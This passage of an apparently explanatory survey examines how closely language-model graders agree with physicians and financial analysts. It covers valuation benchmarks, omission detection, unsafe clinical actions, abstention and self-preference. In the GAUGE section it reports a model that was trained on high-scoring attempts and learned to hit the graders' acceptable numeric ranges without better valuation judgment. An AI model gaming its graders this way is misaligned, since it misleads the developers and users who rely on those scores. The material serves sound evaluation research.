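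A fair test of whether a grader can replace a doctor would need several doctors per answer. Researchers could then compare the grader, and each doctor in turn, with the majority of the other doctors, and count dangerous errors separately. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* comes close to that comparison with its seven doctors, but only for whether facts are present in a summary. HealthBench has far more data on the open-ended answers that graders score in training, but 94% of its cases have only two doctors, so when they disagree there is no majority to compare the grader with.

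## How closely graders agree with financial professionals

Financial work often combines figures that anyone can look up with estimates on which good analysts differ. To value a company, an analyst takes past revenue from its filings, forecasts the next few years and converts the forecast cash flows into a value per share, using a higher discount rate for a riskier company. A grader can check last year's revenue against the filings and confirm that the balance sheet balances, but no filing contains next year's growth or the correct discount rate.

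Investment returns are hard to use for settling these questions because they arrive late and depend heavily on luck. Suppose a model's stock recommendations beat the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, which would be an excellent record, but individual results typically fall 30 points above or below that average. The average of n independent recommendations then has a standard error of 30 ÷ √n points, so it takes about 900 recommendations before the 2-point advantage is twice the error. Waiting a year for each reward is also impractical in training. Using past returns removes the wait, but the model's training data may include how those investments turned out. For most open-ended work, the grader therefore has to substitute for an analyst, and its agreement with one analyst means little if analysts disagree with each other.

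### Analysts graded against one another

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, measured how much financial analysts disagree with each other. They took 137 valuation workbooks that practising analysts had built for commercial work, covering 65 companies with two or three independent models of each. They used one analyst's workbook as the answer key for another's, then swapped the roles. A revenue forecast passed if it was within 5% of the key, a share price if it was within 10%, and the discount rate, or weighted average cost of capital (WACC), if it was within half a percentage point. A workbook's score was the share of its comparable figures that passed.

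The median score was 0.33, and 92.6% of the 108 comparisons scored below 0.70. With tolerances four times as wide, the median rose to 0.80, but a third of the comparisons still scored below 0.70. Agreement varied greatly between quantities.

| Quantity | Pass rate, standard tolerance | Pass rate, three times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-free interest rate | 66% | 90% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | 60% |
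| Extra return expected from shares | 42% | 81% |
| Tax rate | 32% | 66% |
| Beta (sensitivity to the market) | 27% | 67% |
| Long-run growth | 27% | 47% |
| Value per share | 24% | 53% |
| WACC | 13% | 56% |

Analysts agreed most on the risk-free rate, which they can read from the bond market, and least on the WACC, which combines several of the other estimates. The median gap between two analysts' WACCs was 1.47 percentage points, which can change a valuation by a fifth. For example, a company that will generate $100 million next year, with cash flow growing by 2% a year forever, is worth 100 ÷ (0.08 − 0.02), or about $1,670 million, at a WACC of 8%. At 9.47%, it is worth about $1,340 million.

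Some of the disagreement may come from timing. The risk-free rates failed to match in a third of comparisons, which suggests that some analysts worked on different dates or chose different bonds. Lu and colleagues repeated the test with models that used data from the same fiscal year. The median score stayed at 0.33, and share values differed by more than 10% in all 14 comparisons. But interest rates also change within a year, so this test doesn't rule out timing. The sample also has only about 54 separate pairs of workbooks, because each pair is counted twice, once in each direction.

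Even so, the result means that a grader that treats one analyst's model as the reference answer would fail most professionals. In training, such a grader would reward the policy for copying that analyst's habits and penalize it for equally defensible choices.

### Different checks for different questions

Lu and colleagues designed a benchmark called GAUGE around this problem. An AI agent receives three years of a company's financial statements and must produce a full valuation workbook, a short investment memo and a list of sourced assumptions. GAUGE scores the result on 56 items using three methods.

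| Method | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software check | 29 | Whether the historical figures match the source data |
| Language-model grader with a rubric | 23 | Whether the revenue forecast follows real economic drivers |
| Numerical rule | 4 | Whether the WACC lies within the range that professionals use |

Software also looks for eight structural faults, such as a balance sheet that doesn't balance or a forecast typed in as fixed numbers instead of formulas. Each fault caps the total score, so good work elsewhere can't make up for a serious fault, as with the safety penalty in *ProMedical*. One workbook passed 96% of its items, but its balance sheet didn't balance in any of the five forecast years. Adding up the items would have given it 60 out of 100, and the cap reduced this to 40.

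For the WACC, the rule first accepts any figure within 3.74 percentage points of the one in a professional's workbook. Only a tenth of the analyst pairs differed by more than that. It then excludes figures outside the usual range for the industry. Suppose the professional used 9% and the industry range is 7% to 11%. Any WACC from 7% to 11% gets full marks, and one outside that range but between 5% and 13% gets partial marks. Accepting a range is fairer than requiring a single answer, but much less demanding. The company in the earlier example is worth 1.8 times as much at 7% as at 11%.

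The team tested this trade-off with professional figures it hadn't used to calculate the ranges. The industry ranges accepted 80.8% of the genuine figures and rejected 66.1% of the same figures after the team shifted them by twice the typical disagreement between analysts. The rule can catch an implausible number, but it can't distinguish a well-reasoned 9% from a 9% that the agent picked because most companies are near it.

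One of the four numerical rules compares the agent's forecast profit margin with a hidden figure from a single professional's workbook and gives full marks only for a close match. An analyst with a different but reasonable view of the company would lose marks, which is the problem GAUGE was meant to solve.

Claude Opus 4.8 grades the 23 rubric items. It receives the workbook with its formulas, must cite the cells that support its verdict, and votes five times on each item, with ties going to the lower score. In an audit of 460 cases, it matched the consensus of three experts 86.7% of the time, while the experts matched each other 89.4% of the time. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.81 between the grader and the consensus and 0.85 among the experts. The grader matched the consensus 91.2% of the time on items close to mechanical checks, 85.0% on assumptions and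 82.9% on valuation, so it was weakest where the analysts' own models differed most.

A second grader from another developer, GPT-5.6-sol, gave exactly the same score as Claude on 73.5% of the items both graded, with a weighted kappa of 0.675. It was about 5 points stricter than Claude, and this gap was almost the same for OpenAI's models as for other developers' models. The two graders ranked 26 of 28 pairs of agents in the same order. For training, the disagreements on individual items matter more than the difference in strictness.

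GAUGE's scores also rise with professional experience, which supports its grading without relying on agreement with professionals. Lu and colleagues gave its tasks to 55 people and scored their work in the same way as the AI agents'. Senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2, and every senior analyst outscored every junior one. Some of the difference reflects unfinished work and structural faults, but the groups also differed widely on items that require judgment, with pass rates of 89%, 59% and 45%. The best of the 24 AI agents, Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4.

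A model may still learn to score well more easily than it learns good judgment. Lu and colleagues trained a model on 146 attempts selected for their scores. Its valuation score rose by 8.4 points, its score for assumptions fell by 4.9, and its overall score hardly changed. It gained mostly on items with numerical rules. The model had apparently learned the range of acceptable numbers without getting better at deriving them.

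### Verdicts on written criteria

Most financial graders read a written answer instead of a workbook and decide whether it meets each criterion in a rubric. Akyürek and colleagues tested this kind of grading on 101 tasks from PRBench. Two experts and three language models checked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against the rubrics. At the benchmark's average rubric length, each rater would have given about 3,500 verdicts.

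| Rater | Average kappa with the experts | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 is slightly ahead of the second expert on kappa and slightly behind on macro F1, so the two are effectively tied. But Akyürek and colleagues combine finance with law in their published figures and don't report finance separately. If half the tasks were legal and the kappa for those were 0.70, the kappa for finance would be about 0.5.

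The experts agreed with each other much more closely than the HealthBench physicians, whose macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. The rules for writing the rubrics probably helped. Each criterion had to test one thing, contain all the information needed to check it, and be objective enough that most readers would reach the same verdict. For example, in a task about keeping a bank's liquidity above the legal minimum during a market shock, one criterion gives 10 points for at least three numerical early-warning triggers. Experts can count the triggers without judging whether they are sensible for that bank.

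Other experts reviewed the finished rubrics and judged 93.9% of the criteria accurate and relevant. This doesn't show whether the rubrics leave out something important, because the reviewers didn't write their own criteria.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate figure for finance. Professionals in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry wrote tasks that call for a report of several pages, wrote the criteria, and used them to mark three models' answers. The team then compared the verdicts of more than 40 language models with those of the professionals. The table gives the macro F1 for four of these models.

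| Grader | Finance | Consulting | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.762 | 0.693 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.710 | 0.800 | 0.809 | 0.692 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with reasoning effort varied by field | 0.722 | 0.797 | 0.895 | 0.689 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.719 | 0.826 | 0.873 | 0.702 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the 8-billion-parameter Llama by more than 0.11 in consulting and physics but by only 0.017 in finance, where no grader in the comparison scored above 0.734. Since a much stronger model barely improves on a weak one there, the problem may lie in the criteria or the human verdicts instead of the graders.

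Wang and colleagues checked the human verdicts by having two more experts in the relevant field mark 1,127 of them again. Agreement was very high (kappa 0.912), but this figure combines all four fields, so agreement in finance could be lower. The finance result may also be affected by the grader seeing the answer and the criterion but not the original question. One finance criterion requires a memo to state that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could harm its rating profile. If the memo says only that the rating depends on prudent management of cash, the right verdict depends on how explicit the client needed the memo to be. The comparison also used only half of the 80 tasks, including about ten in finance, so a few badly worded rubrics could lower the result for every grader.

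ProfBench also penalizes graders that treat developers unequally, for example by favouring answers from their own developer:

bias towards a model = share of criteria the grader marks as met − share the human marks as met

bias index = highest bias − lowest bias

overall score = macro F1 − bias index

GPT-4.1 was too generous to all three models that wrote answers, by 5.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 5.0 for Grok 4 and 4.6 for DeepSeek-R1. Because these errors were similar, its bias index is just 0.9. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was almost exactly right about o3 but about 5 points too harsh on the other two, for an index of 5.1. A developer can use the index to choose a fairer grader, but it doesn't correct any verdicts, and a high value doesn't always mean favouritism. GPT-4.1-nano, another OpenAI model, had an index of 13.8 because it was far too harsh on o3.

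This kind of bias matters more for benchmarks than for training, where every answer in a group comes from the same policy. It would affect training only if the grader actually preferred a writing style that some answers in the group showed more than others.

The highest kappa in finance for a grader applying rubrics to written answers is also the hardest to interpret. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, which introduces the Chinese benchmark CNFinBench, reports a mean kappa of 0.74 between language models and three financial professionals, on a tenth of the samples from every task without a fixed answer. But the appendix says that the experts assessed the samples and that the kappa is an average over pairs of experts, which would measure how well the experts agreed with each other.

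The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a grader passes 20 non-compliant answers and all three experts say it was wrong each time. The experts agree perfectly with one another and not at all with the grader. The mean of the appendix's averages for the 21 tasks is also about 0.72, not 0.74. Those averages range from 0.63 for long conversations to 0.81 for quantitative investing, with 0.70 for regulatory compliance. Agreement was better on calculations than on extended advice, whichever pairs of raters these figures describe.

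CNFinBench's other checks measure the graders' consistency. Rewording the graders' prompts changed scores by an average of 3.6 points, and different graders ranked the tested models in similar orders. Graders that all miss the same problems could still pass both checks.

### When near-perfect agreement is easy

*FinReportBench* (Tang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.6% to 100% agreement between graders and financial professionals. Three senior professionals jointly sorted 18 financial reports into three tiers. The top tier contained three genuine published reports, the middle tier two generated reports with a recognizable professional form, and the bottom tier the other 13 generated reports. The team then checked whether each grader gave the higher-tier report the higher score in the 71 pairs of reports from different tiers. Two graders did so in all 71 pairs, and a third grader did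 so in 70.

The tiers made the pairs easy to rank. Of the 71 pairs, 45 compare a genuine report with a generated one (3 × 15), and the other 26 compare a middle-tier report with a bottom-tier one (2 × 13). Every pair includes at least one of the same five reports, so a grader that recognizes those five gets every pair right. A crude rule that checks only for the names of a publisher and an analyst might well get the first 45 right.

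The eighteen reports form 153 pairs, but the test leaves out the 82 in which both reports are in the same tier, and 78 of those are pairs of bottom-tier reports. A training loop depends on such close comparisons, because a policy's answers to one question will usually be of similar quality. The experts also ranked the reports as a group, so the result doesn't show how often they would have disagreed.

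The rubric measures form more than analysis. Its 35 items include page layout, the publisher's identity, risk disclosures and chart labels. These matter to an institution, and all 75 generated reports in a pilot study got the lowest possible rating from the experts, partly because they lacked such features. But a well-presented report with a foolish forecast could score well, and the near-perfect agreement doesn't show that the graders would detect the bad forecast.

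### When the grader doesn't know the answer

Some financial questions have a right answer that takes expertise to find. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 such questions with full solutions. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease starting on 1 April 2023 affects a company's accounts for 2023. The company pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. Under the simplified treatment for low-value assets, it spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the lease, so the expense is $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months in 2023. A grader that confuses the expense with the first payment would accept $3,000 and reject the correct answer.

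The team had six models answer these questions and 40 general questions in mathematics and reasoning. Three people judged whether each answer was correct. Five of the models then graded the answers, and the team separated the questions each grader had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows three of the graders' agreement with the human verdicts, measured by kappa.

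| Grader | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: expert's reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, graders agreed with financial professionals at close to chance level on questions the graders couldn't answer themselves. A reference written by an expert largely fixed this, and the small Qwen model with one graded better than GPT-4o without one. Letting GPT-4o write its own reference didn't help on the questions it had got wrong, where kappa was 0.13, presumably because the reference contained the same mistake. Graders were also more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had written it themselves.

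A faulty reference can be worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders' overall kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Kappa was 0.61 with answers that GPT-4o had written and people had verified, not far below the 0.69 for references written by experts. A developer could therefore save time by having experts check a model's solutions instead of writing their own. This check matters because Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the references GPT-4 had written for the 40 general questions were wrong or badly reasoned.

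All three human judges agreed on only 54% of the answers, even though they had a reference solution and each question was designed to have one answer. Some of the disagreement came from judges choosing "not sure", which was one of their options. The team excluded the 14% of answers without a clear majority verdict, so the kappas are probably higher than they would be across everything a policy might write.

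The graders in this experiment date from 2024, and GPT-4o answered only 68% of the finance questions correctly. A current model would answer more of them and should grade them better. It would still struggle with harder questions, and GAUGE suggests which ones. Claude Opus 4.8 is a far stronger grader than any in this experiment, but it agreed with experts less on valuation than on mechanical items. A strong grader also doesn't help much if the policy is equally strong, because the two may fail on the same questions.

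### Tools, rubrics and separate steps

The grader in *FrontierFinance* can also search company filings and read spreadsheets, so it can compare a revenue figure with the original source or check whether a total comes from a formula. These tools alone did not make it a good judge of financial models. The correlation between its scores and the experts' was 0.20 without a detailed rubric and 0.62 with one. Squaring these correlations shows that the grader's scores can account for 4% of the variation in the experts' scores without the rubric and 38% with it.

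A grader can check last year's revenue against a filing, but the rubric determines how much an error in the tax rate should count and whether a missing debt schedule is worse than an optimistic forecast. A developer who has to choose between giving a grader more tools and paying an analyst to write rubrics should probably pay the analyst first.

BigFinanceBench, a 2026 benchmark for AI agents that do financial research, grades each step of a derivation, which can expose errors that a check of the final figure would miss. Suppose a business is worth $1,000 million, owes $300 million, holds $50 million in cash and has 100 million shares. Each share is worth (1,000 − 300 + 50) ÷ 100, or $7.50. An agent that leaves out the cash gets $7.00, which is within 10% of the right answer and would pass under the tolerance that Lu and colleagues used for share values.

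Checking steps works well for a calculation like this, but judgment is still hard to grade. Lu and colleagues list FrontierFinance and BigFinanceBench among the benchmarks that grade against an expert's own solution. If one step is choosing a discount rate, the grader may reject a reasonable rate because it differs from the expert's, and then reject every later figure that depends on it.

### Thinner evidence than in medicine

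| Study | Human evidence | Grader with experts | Experts with each other | Separate result for finance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 460 cases, 3 experts | Weighted kappa 0.81 | Weighted kappa 0.85 | Yes |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 101 tasks, 2 experts | Kappa 0.605 (GPT-4.1) | Kappa 0.589 | No, combined with law |
| Wang and colleagues | About 10 finance tasks | Macro F1 0.72 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Kappa 0.912 | For the grader only |
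| *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* | A tenth of samples, 3 experts | Kappa 0.74, if the main text is right | Unclear | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | 18 reports, 3 experts | 70 or 71 of 71 pairs | Not measured | Yes |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 1,200 answers, 3 verdicts each | Kappa 0.46 or 0.16 without a reference (GPT-4o) | Unanimous on 54% | No, about a fifth are general questions |

Of these, the audit by Lu and colleagues is the best evidence that a grader can come close to financial experts, because it covers only finance and compares the grader and the experts on the same work. But it has only 460 cases, compared with 29,511 in the HealthBench validation. The medical studies also include real exchanges with patients at the Mayo Clinic and a count of how often a grader rated a dangerous diagnosis as safe. None of the six financial studies uses real exchanges with clients or counts how often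 a grader approved advice that could cause a serious loss.

Finance has better evidence than medicine in one respect, because Lu and colleagues compared complete pieces of work that analysts had produced independently for paying clients. Most of the medical studies asked clinicians to rate answers that someone else had written. Professionals may disagree more about what to do than about whether a finished answer is acceptable. An analyst who would have chosen a WACC of 8% might still accept a colleague's 9%. So the median score of 0.33 doesn't mean that analysts would reject two-thirds of each other's figures on review, and it isn't comparable with the physicians' kappas.

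The time experts need explains part of the difference in depth. A physician can judge one criterion in minutes, while the experts in *FrontierFinance* needed 8 to 10 hours to build a single discounted cash flow model. At that rate, building second models for 100 companies would take about 1,000 hours. Judging written answers takes much less time, and some of the most useful verdicts already exist. For example, Akyürek and colleagues could separate finance from law in their 101 tasks without any new expert verdicts.

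## Errors that agreement scores hide

An agreement score averages over all the answers in a sample, so it can be high even when a grader misses every error of one kind. Suppose an expert rejects 20 of 100 answers, 18 for a false statement and 2 for a missing warning. A grader that catches every false statement but neither missing warning agrees with the expert 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.94. To find such gaps, researchers have to check one kind of error at a time, usually by planting errors or asking experts to recheck one kind of verdict.

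### Missing information

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In three published audits of these notes, between 54% and 86% of the errors were omissions, such as an allergy that the patient mentioned but the note left out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders detect such omissions. The lead author's company, Composo, runs graders of this kind in production.

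The team started with the transcripts of 112 consultations. A language model extracted the important facts from each transcript, and the team repaired the matching note until it contained all of them. They then made 293 copies that each omitted one fact and 202 that each added or altered one statement. The team measured how often a grader scored the altered copy below the complete note, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%.

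Eight versions of the grader, all using the same model with different instructions, scored the altered copy of a note lower than the original in 79% to 94% of pairs when the copy contained something false, but in only 50% to 63% when something was missing. In practice, a grader sees one note at a time, without a complete version for comparison. Under that condition, the best of the eight flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

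Graders probably miss omissions more often than factual errors because an omission leaves no statement to check. A grader can compare a wrong dose in a note with the transcript, but when the note leaves out a penicillin allergy, nothing in the note prompts the grader to look for it. Human reviewers don't seem to miss omissions more often than factual errors. In a separate study of planted errors in messages to patients, physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

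The obvious remedies mostly made the grader flag more notes without making it more accurate. Telling a yes-or-no grader to check for completeness raised the share of omissions it flagged from 10% to 40%, but also raised the share of complete notes it flagged from 9% to 32%. Neither asking eight times instead of once nor automatically optimizing the prompt helped much.

Listing the facts first helped. In one method, a model extracts the facts from the transcript without seeing the note, rates how serious it would be to omit each one, and checks whether the note includes each one. The other method combines the listing and checking in a single prompt and lets the model reason before it answers.

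| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score (best of eight versions) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt costs about 5 cents per note, roughly a tenth of the price of the separate checks when each consultation has one note. But it returns only a score, while the separate checks identify the missing fact. The single prompt detected 58.9% of omissions rated critical, and the separate checks detected 39.7%.

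Averaging the checks can also hide omissions. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average, so complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a smaller set of notes, flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while averaging the same verdicts caught 7.6% at the same rate of false fails. The usual rubric reward is also an average, so a missing warning will hardly affect it unless the rubric gives that warning a large weight.

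Even the better method misses almost two-thirds of the omissions. It does especially badly when the omitted fact still appears elsewhere in the note, for example when a finding is missing from the examination section but the conclusion refers to it. It caught 4 of 57 such cases. It also needed a new cut-off for notes from commercial scribes, because the original would have flagged 44% of the notes in which reviewers had verified no error.

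The results also depend on the model. A Gemini model with one of the original prompts flagged about 20% of omissions and at most 4% of complete notes. It still found false statements much more easily than missing ones.

A grader that applies a good rubric should avoid part of this problem, because a criterion such as "Tells the patient to inform the warfarin clinic" names the fact to check for. The problem remains for broad criteria such as "covers all the relevant risks", and for anything the rubric's author forgot to list. Models also have this weakness outside medicine. In AbsenceBench, a general test that Fox and colleagues cite, models found insertions far more reliably than deletions, even though they could see both the original document and the edited copy. An investment memo that leaves out a condition on the company's debt should be just as hard to grade, but nobody appears to have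 tested this in finance.

### Unsafe actions

Some medical models look up test results in a patient's electronic record and order drugs, and a grader has to decide whether they did so safely. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 faults in correct runs on MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system. Each faulty run contained one mistake, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight models graded the faulty runs and the correct originals separately.

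The graders' accuracy depended heavily on what they could see. An agent that orders potassium without first checking the patient's potassium level can end with the same final message as a careful agent. When graders saw only that message, they flagged over half of the correct runs and flagged faulty runs no more often. When they saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the record system's replies, they flagged 6% of the correct runs and flagged faulty runs 75 percentage points more often. Adding the replies to the actions alone widened the gap by 39 points.

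The agent's own reasoning did not help overall. It reduced detection of misreported values by 18 points, perhaps because fluent explanations made the false values look plausible.

Ghafouri also tested a rule-based program that checks such things as patient identity, doses and required tests. It doesn't use the benchmark's reference answers.

| Planted fault | Number | Caught by the rule-based checker | Caught by a majority of graders |
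|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required test skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 71% | 87% |

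Together, the checker and the majority caught 97%. One or the other caught every case of seven of the eight kinds of fault, so the remaining misses must all be misreported values, and they make up about a fifth of that group. The graders scored 87% overall but missed two-thirds of the misreported values, which the overall figure doesn't show. MedAgentBench's own grading program did better overall, with 91%, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required test.

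The 97% probably overstates how well the combination works. Ghafouri kept only original runs that had already passed the rule-based checker, so the checker could not wrongly fail any of them, and several of the checker's rules closely match the planted faults. Real faults would also be much rarer than the planted ones. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best single grader's warnings would be correct.

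Better information would not prevent every miss, because graders sometimes approve errors they already have the information to catch. Ghafouri examined 40 verdicts that wrongly called a run safe, and in nine of them the grader's explanation described a contradiction between the reported value and the record. CLExEval's medical grader approved every failed diagnosis even though it had the correct one. A stricter instruction, such as "any contradiction with the record is a fail", might help in such cases, although a general safety checklist changed the results only slightly.

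Medical training did not help here either. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while Gemma 3, the general model of the same size, missed none. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, and no clinician reviewed the study's ratings of harm, but any medical grader ought to catch a tenfold overdose.

No similar study seems to exist for finance. Most of the faults have close equivalents there, such as an order placed in the wrong client's account, an extra zero in an order's size, or a skipped check on whether an investment suits the client. An experiment with a simulated brokerage would be fairly easy to build.

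### Verdicts without caution

Doctors can decline to judge an answer when they lack the knowledge to do so. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) compared how often doctors and graders decline in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Their benchmark, MedQADE, contains 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards, each answered by five language models. Ten physicians and nine graders could mark each answer correct or incorrect, or abstain.

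The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, did about as well as a typical physician on the usual measure, agreement with the physician panel. All ten physicians judged the answers to 200 of the questions. The average kappa between each physician and the majority of the other nine was 0.709, and Gemini 3 Flash's kappa with the majority of all ten was 0.694.

The physicians became more cautious as the questions got harder. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. At that rate, a typical physician would have declined to judge about 110 of the 800 answers to the hardest questions. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two best graders, never abstained. The two smallest graders abstained on 4% to 6% of answers, but hardly more often on hard questions than on easy ones, so their abstentions don't look like caution.

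Kappa could not show the difference because it excludes every answer on which either side abstained. If a physician declines to judge an answer that the grader confidently approves, that answer is not counted.

A model grader may have less reason to abstain than a doctor. Most of the physicians worked in neurology, and a neurologist might decline to judge an answer about childbirth that a model with broader knowledge could assess correctly. But Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the panel on about 12% of the answers and signalled no doubt about any of them. Offering "abstain" as an option was not enough, and Philipp and colleagues did not test other ways to encourage abstention.

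When a grader abstains in a training loop, the software could ignore the criterion or send the answer to an expert. Without abstentions, a guess counts as much as a well-founded verdict. No one seems to have compared how often analysts and graders decline to judge financial answers.

### Correct answers that a grader rejects

Most studies of graders focus on false passes, because these can let a dangerous answer through. In *ECG-LLM*, Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025) found the opposite error, correct answers that had been marked wrong. They trained models on literature about electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and used DeepSeek-R1 to decide whether the models' answers were correct. They also gave the grader the passage each question came from.

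An expert then rechecked 20 of the verdicts. All 13 answers the grader had accepted were correct. Of the 7 it had rejected, 3 were correct, 1 was partly correct and 3 were wrong. If the partly correct answer counts as wrong, the grader agreed with the expert on 85% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.63. Those scores would look respectable beside many results in medicine and finance, even though nearly half of the rejections were mistaken.

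Because there were only seven rejections, the true share of mistaken ones could be anywhere from about 16% to 75%. The lack of false passes is also weak evidence, because a grader that was wrong about one acceptance in five could still get 13 right in a row by luck. In the larger Mayo Clinic study, physicians disagreed with 50 of the grader's 372 rejections, or 13%, which suggests a lower rate of mistaken rejections.

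In the electrocardiogram check, the grader rejected 3 of the 16 answers that the expert considered correct, or 19%. This rate differs from the share of rejections that are mistaken, which matters to a hospital that has staff review every rejection. The share of correct answers rejected matters more in training, where each of those three answers would have earned a low reward.

Ahrens and colleagues did not investigate the cause. The grader may have compared answers too closely with the source passage and rejected correct ones that were worded differently. The researchers suggest replacing the two verdicts with finer categories, such as "correct but incomplete", which might help with partly correct answers. Rechecking only the rejections would take less work than rechecking everything, as long as rejections are a minority.

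In finance, the closest evidence is about the answer key. Lu and colleagues showed that most other professionals' work would fail if it were graded against one analyst's valuation. No one seems to have run a check like Ahrens and colleagues' on a financial grader's rejections, although one analyst could do it in an afternoon.

### A preference for machine-written text

Graders may also favour answers because of who or what wrote them. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) used 157 questions that prostate cancer patients had sent to the Mayo Clinic. Each had a real reply from the care team, and a GPT-4 bot wrote a second one. Clinicians and four language models scored both replies without being told which was which.

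The clinicians rated the care team's replies higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot's higher only for empathy. They also judged more of the bot's replies to be unusable or in need of major editing. When a patient asked about an itchy rash, for instance, the bot gave generic anti-itch advice without asking what kind of rash it was. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, used as graders, rated the bot's replies higher on all four qualities, and each gave them total scores about 1.9 points higher out of 20. The published scores for a fourth model, GPT-4, contradict the written finding that it also rated the bot higher.

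Hao and colleagues partly attribute the result to self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing. But GPT-4o, which comes from the same developer as the bot's model, did not favour the bot more than Gemini and Llama did. A general preference for the style of language models fits the figures better. The clinicians may also have been biased, because they came from the same specialty at the same clinic and may have shared the care team's habits. The grader models are now old, and newer ones might do better.

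In MedQADE, Philipp and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing each grader's verdicts on its own answers with unrelated models' verdicts on the same answers. Four of five graders marked their own answers correct more often than the unrelated models did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. In five of six comparisons, graders also favoured other models from their own family, by 4 to 12 points. However, this measure doesn't subtract a grader's general leniency. A grader that was 10 points more lenient with every model would appear to favour itself by 10 points.

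In training, a grader's preference for machine-written text matters most when the developer adds a physician's answer to the group as an example to imitate. The grader could then rank that answer below the policy's own attempts, and training would push the policy away from it.

The evidence from finance is mixed on whether graders favor their own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders were more likely to pass wrong answers they had written. In the study of investment decisions described next, Claude ranked first among four models and still ranked first when the team removed it from the graders.

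### Length, style and coverage

Graders have a reputation for rewarding long, confident answers. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested this with short explanations of cryptocurrency trading decisions. Four language models made 1,000 decisions and explained each one. The team added 50 explanations that were long, confident and wrong, and 50 that were correct but very short. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini graded all the explanations on a five-point scale.

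| Explanations | Average score |
|---|---|
| Written by the four models in the normal way | 4.35 |
| Correct but very short | 1.54 |
| Long, confident and wrong | 1.44 |

The graders gave low scores to confidently worded, wrong explanations. But they also scored short, correct explanations 2.81 points below the normal ones and only slightly above the wrong ones.

Chang and colleagues describe this as a sharp penalty for explanations under about 60 tokens, but their own results make that unlikely. Gemini wrote 84% of its normal explanations in fewer than 60 tokens, yet its average score was within 0.02 points of those of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3, which rarely or never wrote such short ones. If every short explanation had lost 2.81 points, Gemini's average would have been more than two points lower.

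A better explanation is the rubric, which includes scores for handling uncertainty and for awareness of the portfolio's constraints. The team deliberately left hedging out of its short explanations, so one that named a sensible trade and three good reasons for it could lose marks on several qualities at once. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate a dislike of terse writing from a demand for full coverage. The distinction matters to developers because replacing the graders won't fix a rubric that requires too much.

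The study also shows how a good overall score can hide poor agreement on one criterion. The average weighted kappa between pairs of graders was 0.72 for the overall score and ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 for five of the six qualities, but it was only 0.20 for constraint awareness. These figures measure only how well the three graders agreed with one another, because no investment professionals took part. Chang and colleagues argue that professionals could not have settled which grades were right, because they don't know future returns either, but a professional could still check whether a trade breaks a stated limit.

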